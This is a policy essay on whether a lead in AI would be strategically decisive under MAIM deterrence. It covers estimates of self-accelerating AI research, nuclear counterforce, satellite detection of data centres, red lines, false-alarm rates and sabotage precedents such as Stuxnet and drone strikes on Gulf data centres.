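MAIM and the race it tries to prevent would both lose much of their point if an AI lead were worth little. The idea that a lead would be decisive combines three claims: AI research may speed itself up, this may turn a small lead in time into a large gap in capability, and that gap may give the leading state military dominance, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that AI does all of a company's research, for example, would not show whether AI can find nuclear-armed submarines.

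### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and an AI can lead a project without speeding it up. The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog. This spending indicates how heavily researchers use the agents but doesn't measure how much they gain from them.

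Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers hired nobody and bought no more chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Three numbers give the strength of the loop:

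- *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 per cent more research effort.
- *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on that score. If *c* is 6.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 of a point.

The acceleration sustains itself when

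*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put *c* at about 6.5. With these values, *u* has to be above 0.15, meaning each extra point must make research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In an Anthropic survey, engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain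 itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of training, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times. Using that figure in their formula raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

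There are also reasons to expect a speed-up to run out. Automated researchers would need chips to run experiments, and they would have to share whatever chips were available. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A shortage of good training data could also slow automated researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. An agent that can find only the easy improvements would progress quickly at first and then stop, like a robot that can reach only the low branches.

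However, the lack of a visible acceleration is not very reassuring. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for epidemics. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In this model, developers can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and they can also make rapid progress without ever reaching it. So Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling is good evidence about the recent past but weaker evidence about next year.

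Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts are more than a year old, and most of the evidence above is newer.

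### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. This finding doesn't show how far apart the countries are in science or engineering, or how good either country's unreleased models are.

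In the earlier example of a recursion, a tenfold speed-up turned a six-month lead into a gap of five years of progress at the old pace. That is about the gap between the AI of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and the AI of 2026. A 1.5-fold speed-up would turn the same lead into a gap of nine months, only three months more than the leader started with.

Uncertainty about the speed-up matters much more than uncertainty about the present lead. A lead of 4 to 7 months becomes a gap of 40 to 70 months with a tenfold speed-up, but only 6 to 10.5 months with a 1.5-fold speed-up.

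Several things could also keep the gap smaller. In each row of this table, the leader starts six months ahead. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | Gap six months later, in months of earlier progress |
|---|---|
| The leader speeds up tenfold | 60 |
| The leader speeds up 1.5-fold | 9 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, but returns to its old pace after 24 months' worth of progress | 28 |
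| The rival was already working at double pace, and starts its own tenfold speed-up after three months | 30 |
| The rival steals the leader's model after three months, then speeds up fivefold | 15 |

When the speed-up levels off, the large gap is temporary. The leader uses up the easy gains in about ten weeks and goes back to its old pace. The rival reaches the same gains six months later, uses them up in another ten weeks, and is then six months behind again. By then the leader has had a big advantage for a little over eight months.

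Theft works even faster, because the rival gets three months of accelerated research at once. But a stolen model needs chips to run on, and a rival with fewer chips will fall behind again unless it keeps stealing. In the table, such a rival is assumed to progress at only half the leader's pace.

If nothing closes the gap and both states eventually work at ten times the old pace, the rival stays six months behind, a gap that would have taken 60 months to cover at the old pace. Whether the time gap or the progress gap matters more depends on what the leader can do in six months.

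### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to escape nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could make this possible in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. They see three routes: an attacker could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications through which leaders would order retaliation, or shoot down whatever missiles were left.

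Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy, and a single missed one might carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But covering a large part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones and sensors, and the other side would interfere with them. The other side could also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

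Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding trucks in large sets of images. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, deploying dummy trucks, and driving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

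It is unclear whether AI will favour the side that hides or the side that searches. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests in which AI could change warfare, but offers only a preliminary assessment. Edward Geist, a co-author, has argued that AI may do more for deception than for detection. AI could become a "fog of war machine", a phrase that appears in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist's argument is plausible because a program that can recognise a real launcher can also help its owner design a dummy that would fool other programs.

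An attacker has to destroy every weapon at about the same time. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If the chances are independent, it destroys all the submarines 60 per cent of the time, all the launchers 37 per cent of the time, and everything 22 per cent of the time. The chances might not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet, or a good decoy could save much of it. The attacker couldn't find out by testing, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war.

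Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more about attacks on command systems, because AI is already useful for hacking and outsiders know little about how vulnerable these systems are. But the American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to launch missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an attacker could disable communications only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact.

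Missile defence must intercept warheads that arrive within half an hour at 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among hundreds of decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Fearon mentions bombs smuggled across borders like drugs, and Poseidon, an uncrewed, long-range Russian torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor.

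AI could, however, strengthen the leading state's position in a crisis well before it made a disarming strike safe. If a first strike and missile defences together stopped 98 per cent of 300 warheads, six would get through. Most academic deterrence theorists would say that no sane leader accepts the loss of six cities. American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that a state that can limit its losses can make more believable threats.

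### Is it only a matter of money?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been impossible mainly because it costs too much. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow what the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while a lagging state would still be paying the old prices.

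In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can win by outspending the defender. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The lagging state could then regain its advantage by adding decoys.

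Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as a guide to what AI could save. Research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for nothing, their costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale notes that engineers do part of the production work too, and that some components sell for many times the price of their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are therefore possible, but his forecast holds only if nearly all of them materialise.

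His argument still exposes a weakness in the more optimistic accounts by Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, which all rely on the defender to respond. Responding takes money and time. Any state can afford dummy trucks, but new submarines are expensive, and a state with expensive engineers could lose a long competition against one whose engineers are nearly free. The ocean is unlikely to become transparent all at once, because Pimpale's laser satellites need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down, and his radar satellites detect wakes only in certain conditions. A government that saw the satellites being launched would have some years to act.

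### From a design to a weapon in service

Designing a weapon is only part of the work needed to field it. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: four to design, four to test and manufacture, and two to train the forces that use it. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon is ready in 6.4 years, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. If AI also halves the time for testing and manufacture, the weapon is ready in 4.4 years.

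A rival that starts its own speed-up six months after the leader, and is just as good at building things, fields the same weapon six months after the leader does. The 60-month gap in research becomes a six-month gap in deployed weapons. The leader gains a decisive advantage only if it can win within those six months or stop its rival from ever catching up. A rival with fewer chips and worse factories would take longer, giving the leader a better chance.

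Fearon doubts that superior intelligence removes these delays, because people who disagree about costs and priorities have to make thousands of small decisions before an army can use something like a drone swarm. He thinks the biggest military gains from AGI may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, even if another country built AGI first.

Software escapes most of these delays because nobody has to manufacture it. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to appear first in work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and later in messier fields. A leading state might therefore get much better at hacking and at analysing the intelligence it already collects long before it had any new missiles. Winter-Levy warns that a leap in intelligence analysis could open a window of vulnerability without rivals seeing any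 change to react to, whereas they would easily notice millions of ocean sensors. Rideout's plan for quick countermeasures is meant for this sort of window.

Such windows opened at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union had years to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that their conclusions would be much less secure if AI went from below human level to far above it within months. Some delays would remain, because armed forces would have to test the new systems and rewrite their plans, and a president would have to trust that an AI had found every Chinese warhead.

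### Dominance short of disarming a rival

An AI lead could also be very valuable without threatening anyone's nuclear forces. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

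The auction favours a state defending its own survival much more than one defending something it values less. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize or hold disputed territory. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a historic defeat for the United States, though American nuclear weapons would still protect the country itself.

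On the evidence so far, permanent dominance over a nuclear power looks unlikely. It would require a very large and lasting speed-up in research, and rivals would have to fail to respond while the leader turned designs into weapons. A temporary advantage in cyber operations, intelligence and conventional war is much more plausible.

### Why belief may matter as much as the fact

Governments don't need to be sure of any of this to act on it. A state planning a disarming strike needs to be almost certain of success, and few leaders would launch one with the 22 per cent chance in the earlier example. But a government that thought it had a 22 per cent chance of losing its entire deterrent in an afternoon would find that risk intolerable.

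The leader would also find it hard to reassure its rival. To prove that it couldn't find the rival's submarines, it would have to reveal how it looks for them, which would teach the rival how to hide them. The rival might not believe it anyway, since a leader that could find the submarines would also deny it.

A frightened state can protect its weapons in ways that make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving mobile launchers faster, cutting back on communications that an enemy might intercept, and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Pimpale adds larger arsenals, less time to decide, and more reliance on launching at the first warning of an attack. All of these changes could come years before any satellite found a submarine, as could the temptation to attack the leader's AI projects first.

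## Could a rival tell in time?

A frightened government would have to use whatever evidence it had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. The Modern War Institute essay describes how American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they had seen more intelligence. According to the essay, there will probably be nothing like those filters to detect the first superintelligence, and people may take some time to recognise one.

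MAIM works only if states notice a dangerous project while they can still stop it, and leave harmless projects alone. Inspections would help, but a rival would have to agree to them. Until it does, a state depends on satellites, public records, spies and hackers.

### Arnold's objection

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would both be prone to false negatives and false positives. A state could miss a breakthrough and see its rival reach superintelligence first, or it could wrongly conclude that its rival is pulling ahead. In his example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington starts its sabotage plans and China retaliates.

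Arnold thinks *Superintelligence Strategy* relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres. He would add what he calls a second big three: new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. He would also track talent and energy. The table lists these indicators and some ways each could mislead, including some he doesn't discuss.

| Indicator | What a rival could see | How it could mislead |
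|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, imports, factory output | A stockpile may be meant for ordinary cloud services |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | The same building can run a chatbot or train a new model |
| Energy | Power stations and grid connections | Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power |
| Talent | Hiring, publications, travel | Researchers also stop publishing for commercial reasons |
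| Algorithms, architectures and data efficiency | Papers, released models, stolen documents | A company can use its best idea long before it tells anyone |

His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies spent on their best models, and cited better algorithms as one reason. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

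R1 shows that counting chips can lead a government to underestimate a rival. It doesn't show that a country with little compute could leap to superintelligence, since R1 came close to the best American models without overtaking them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its results on standard tests. But a strong correlation across models of very different sizes is little help in judging which of two rivals with similar compute is ahead, because a better algorithm could decide that.

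Fast progress makes timely detection harder. Arnold expects progress to come in bursts, so a laboratory might make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood what was happening. A state with only fragments of evidence could wait for more or attack at once. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier job, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and the Chinese state has fewer limits on its counter-intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. China's advantage might be mildly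 stabilising while the United States leads, because the state with more to fear would also be better able to monitor its rival. That advantage would disappear if American companies tightened their security.

Finally, spying can cause a crisis. The access that lets a state monitor a project also lets it steal the project's secrets, and the victim can't easily tell whether the spies came to monitor or to steal. A state that knows there are spies in its laboratories might feed them reports that understate its progress.

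Arnold proposes that states watch a wider range of indicators, agree on clear thresholds for action and discuss the problem more. The first proposal is weaker than it looks, because the indicators he wants to add are the hardest for a state to see without more of the espionage he fears. A new algorithm may exist only in a few files on a company's computers. Clear thresholds are more promising, but they must be tied to something a rival can observe.

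### What satellites show

Large data centres are easy to observe. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research institute finds and measures them using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its analysts look for cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. They then estimate the number of chips inside, based on which chips the owner was probably buying at the time.

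At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has made larger errors, including an impossibly high figure for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it mistook the type of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

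The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives the previous estimate as 89,000. The correction hardly matters, because Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). If a private institute can establish the site's capacity, an intelligence agency can too.

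Undeclared data centres are harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that satellites could easily detect them holds only for fairly large ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper relies on a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every one above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

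A state trying to hide a site could probably build a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would include one the size of Horinger. Sales records help, since they link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but might still be unable to find around a million chips.

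Power use is another clue, though a state could hide that too. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce more than this, so a government might run a secret site without connecting it to the grid. It might even put the site under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large underwater data centre could be completely hidden once it was running. Satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance. It would also be so slow and expensive to build that only an owner who cared mainly about secrecy would want one.

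The activity inside known data centres is a bigger gap in the evidence than hidden data centres. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data centre, or how much of it. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that its figures show how much power a site could draw, not how much it is drawing, and that one site may run many unrelated jobs. Even an exact meter reading would show that the chips were busy without showing what they were doing.

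### Where could a state draw the line?

A red line is an act that a deterring state says or implies it will respond to. To be useful, it has to be visible to that state, clear to both sides, and early enough to leave time for a response. Of the four main candidates, only building a large new data centre meets all three criteria fairly well, but that line would also cover more harmless activity than any of the others.

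| Red line | Visible from outside? | Clear? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence recursion | Rarely, without a spy | Only in extreme cases | Doubtful |
| A score on tests of capability | For released models | Yes, if both sides accept the test | Doubtful |
| An amount of compute used in training | The chips are visible, their use is not | Yes | Yes, if states keep lowering it |
| A new large data centre | Usually | Yes, apart from errors in measurement | Yes |

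Hendrycks and colleagues favour the first. Thousands of AIs designing their successors without human help would clearly count as a recursion, and a spy who could read the researchers' messages would probably notice it. Satellite images would not reveal it, because a company could start one in an existing data centre by running different software.

A government can check a test score without a spy once the model is public. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it measured how far two Chinese open-weight models were behind on cyber tasks. If a company keeps a model private, the government needs stolen test results or a stolen copy of the model. It would also be reacting to a capability that already existed.

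A limit on compute is precise, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether anyone had exceeded it. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two most lenient. If all the chips at Horinger worked on one training run at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would pass the lowest limit in a little over four hours and the highest in about six months. The building would look the same throughout, so a state that saw it could tell only that its owner was able to break the rule.

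A new data centre gives the earliest warning, since satellites can see workers clearing the land. But it is hard to choose a size threshold that would separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, might already exceed 1,000 MW. Epoch AI put its capacity at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, but the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. Five American sites are due to pass 1,500 MW by the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would reach a threshold of twice the present record in about seven months. A state that attacked every site above such a threshold would mostly be attacking ordinary businesses.

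### Crossing a line gradually

A developer might approach a recursion gradually, which strategists would call salami slicing. MIRI compares this to the small moves by which a state might encroach on Taiwan. Suppose the line is the point at which AI does 90 per cent of a company's research unaided, and that the share rises by two points a month. If a foreign agency's estimates can be wrong by ten points either way, its estimate could reach 90 per cent up to five months before or after the true share does. Each monthly change would be far too small for the agency to detect.

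Developers can also make a model more capable after its original training by training it further on particular tasks, giving it tools, or connecting it to software that lets it plan and check long pieces of work. These changes may take little compute compared with the original training, so they might not exceed a compute limit. A model that scored below a capability threshold in March could be above it in June.

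Companies can use models in their own research before selling them, and outsiders may learn about it only if the companies choose to disclose it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had risen a hundredfold. A foreign government would want to know about such a change, but overhead images cannot show how a company divides up its chips, and a secret military project would not publish the figure.

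A government that knew about a breakthrough would still have to decide how much it mattered, and neither a satellite image nor a stolen test score would settle that. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercises on a simulated AI breakthrough wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival would gain a lasting advantage from its AGI.

### How often would an alarm be right?

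False alarms may be common even if intelligence agencies are good at their job. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has reached a dangerous threshold. The agencies raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if it has, and 10 per cent of the time if it hasn't.

In 1,000 such cases, the rival would have reached the threshold in 50, and the agencies would catch 40 of those. They would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 cases, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be right. False alarms would outnumber correct ones, even with a small error rate, because harmless cases are so much more common than dangerous ones.

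| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The agencies catch every dangerous project | 34% |
| A dangerous project is more likely beforehand (20%, not 5%) | 67% |
| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 77% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |

A state gains much more from learning what harmless projects look like, so that it stops mistaking them for dangerous ones, than from better detection of dangerous projects, which barely helps. A second source also helps a lot, but only if it is independent of the first, so two agencies that rely on the same informant count as one source.

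Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If the agencies checked a harmless rival once a month, with an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, they would have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A government might act on an alarm that it thought was probably false. Suppose it would lose 100 by ignoring a real breakthrough and 20 by successfully sabotaging the rival's project, whether or not the alarm was right. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one in five chance of being right. On the original figures, the government would go ahead, even though the alarm would be false seven times out of ten.

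### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless, but think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, mild sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

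Ambiguity can deter, because a cautious government that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. But in the grid example, everyone would know that a blackout had happened, and the uncertainty would be about how the United States would respond. With AI, a state may not know whether the forbidden act has happened at all. The legal comparison has the same weakness, because a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides, while a government worried about a recursion has to decide before it knows the facts. There may also be other reasons why nobody has attacked the American grid.

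Abecassis fears that a recursion could move too fast for any state to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly governments act. Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion, officials need another month to be convinced, and an attack takes a month to approve and carry out. That four-month response would leave eight months to spare if the recursion took a year and two if it took six months, but it would come too late if the recursion took three. States could save time by preparing their sabotage in advance, but that would not help them notice the recursion sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if waiting for a recursion left too little time, better transparency would let states enforce earlier red lines. That is plausible, but it requires cooperation that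 rivals don't yet have.

Their third answer is that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Arnold's problem would indeed exist anyway, but a policy of threatened sabotage can change how often a false alarm leads to an attack. Suppose 70 out of every 100 alarms are false. If governments act on one alarm in ten, without knowing which are false, they make about seven mistaken attacks. If better preparation and more permissive norms lead them to act on three in ten, they make about 21.

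Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a clear escalation ladder would keep most of those attacks mild, and that transparency would reduce false alarms. Both effects could be large. But a state can prepare sabotage on its own, but needs its rival's help to get inspectors into a data centre. Under the minimal forms of MAIM, states are therefore likely to be ready to attack before they have better evidence.

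## Would sabotage stop a project?

In the earlier illustration, the threat of sabotage deterred a state with nothing to gain from restraint only if its rivals had about a nine in ten chance of stopping its project altogether. Most sabotage only delays a project until the victim repairs the damage. How well MAIM could work as deterrence by denial therefore depends on how long an attack could delay a rich and well-organised project.

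### What an attack can damage

An attacker can disable a data centre's chips without destroying them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Reinforced buildings and air defences help, but they may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the site. The paper also warns that the most advanced projects concentrate a great deal of value in single facilities, and that large training clusters are slow and costly to replace. It is a scoping paper, funded by Google's charitable arm, and leaves most of the questions it raises unanswered.

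The problem may grow as the sites get larger. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two researchers at the US Naval War College, describes American plans for campuses of seven to eleven gigawatts and warns that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen such sites.

However, the most valuable product of an AI project is the model, which is a set of files. Developers can save copies during training and store them elsewhere. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis points out that developers who noticed sabotage late could still go back to the last good copy. If the sabotage went unnoticed for three weeks, they would lose about three weeks' work. Abecassis expects developers to notice long before training ends, because they monitor the model's performance closely.

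Broken equipment takes longer to replace, but Abecassis doubts that a cyberattack could damage enough machines. A country may have several kinds of AI chips, owned by several organisations, whose staff could switch off the power once machines began to fail. He thinks it would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles and drones.

| Kind of attack | What the project loses | How it could recover |
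|---|---|---|
| Tampering with software or training | Work done since the last good copy | Restart from that copy |
| A cyberattack that breaks equipment | Some of its chips | Isolate the others and buy replacements |
| Damage to power or cooling | The use of a site for a time | Install spare parts or move the work |
| Bombing a data centre | The building and its chips | Use other sites and rebuild |
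| Blocking the supply of chips | Growth and replacements | Use installed chips, stockpiles or other suppliers |

Some of these attacks would do more harm together. Blocking the supply of chips does not affect the chips a project already has, but it might prevent a project that had just lost its largest site from replacing it.

Spare capacity would help a project recover. If a project with five equal sites lost one, eight months of remaining work would take ten, while a project with only one site would stop. Even rich governments may have little capacity to spare. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said that the Pentagon and other American security agencies would find it hard to replace lost data centres, particularly in wartime. But a desperate enough government could take over chips from ordinary businesses.

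Chips training a single model have to exchange results constantly, so spreading a training run over distant sites is harder than moving a bank's records. An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse, because it involves thousands of AIs doing research, each of which could run on a small share of the chips. If so, sabotage would work less well against a recursion than against the training that comes before it, although Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter the recursion.

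### Stuxnet

The best-known sabotage of a strategic programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while hiding the cause from their operators. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It seems to have been meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme and make Iranian engineers doubt their equipment.

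According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If a plant permanently lost 11 per cent of its capacity, 24 months of work would take 27. The real delay could have been shorter, because Iran replaced broken machines, or longer, because its engineers had to find out what was wrong. Internal American estimates that became public in 2012 put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran's enrichment had recovered and was still growing. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how fast Iran would have progressed without Stuxnet.

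Natanz was in some ways an easier target than an AI project would be, because it had thousands of similar machines under one operator, who did not at first suspect sabotage. A great power building superintelligence would expect sabotage and look for it. But a delay of a year or two would matter more to a state with a six-month lead in AI than it did to a nuclear programme that had already taken decades.

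### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Physical attacks have a more recent precedent. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain, according to AWS's account, reported in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and fire suppression caused water damage.

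The damage to services seemed limited at first. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres that can take over some of each other's work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages still reached banks and payment services. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed after another strike, and the whole region went offline. At the end of that month, Amazon still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

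On 15 September, with parts of the service down for over six months, AWS admitted that some of the losses were permanent, according to updates quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

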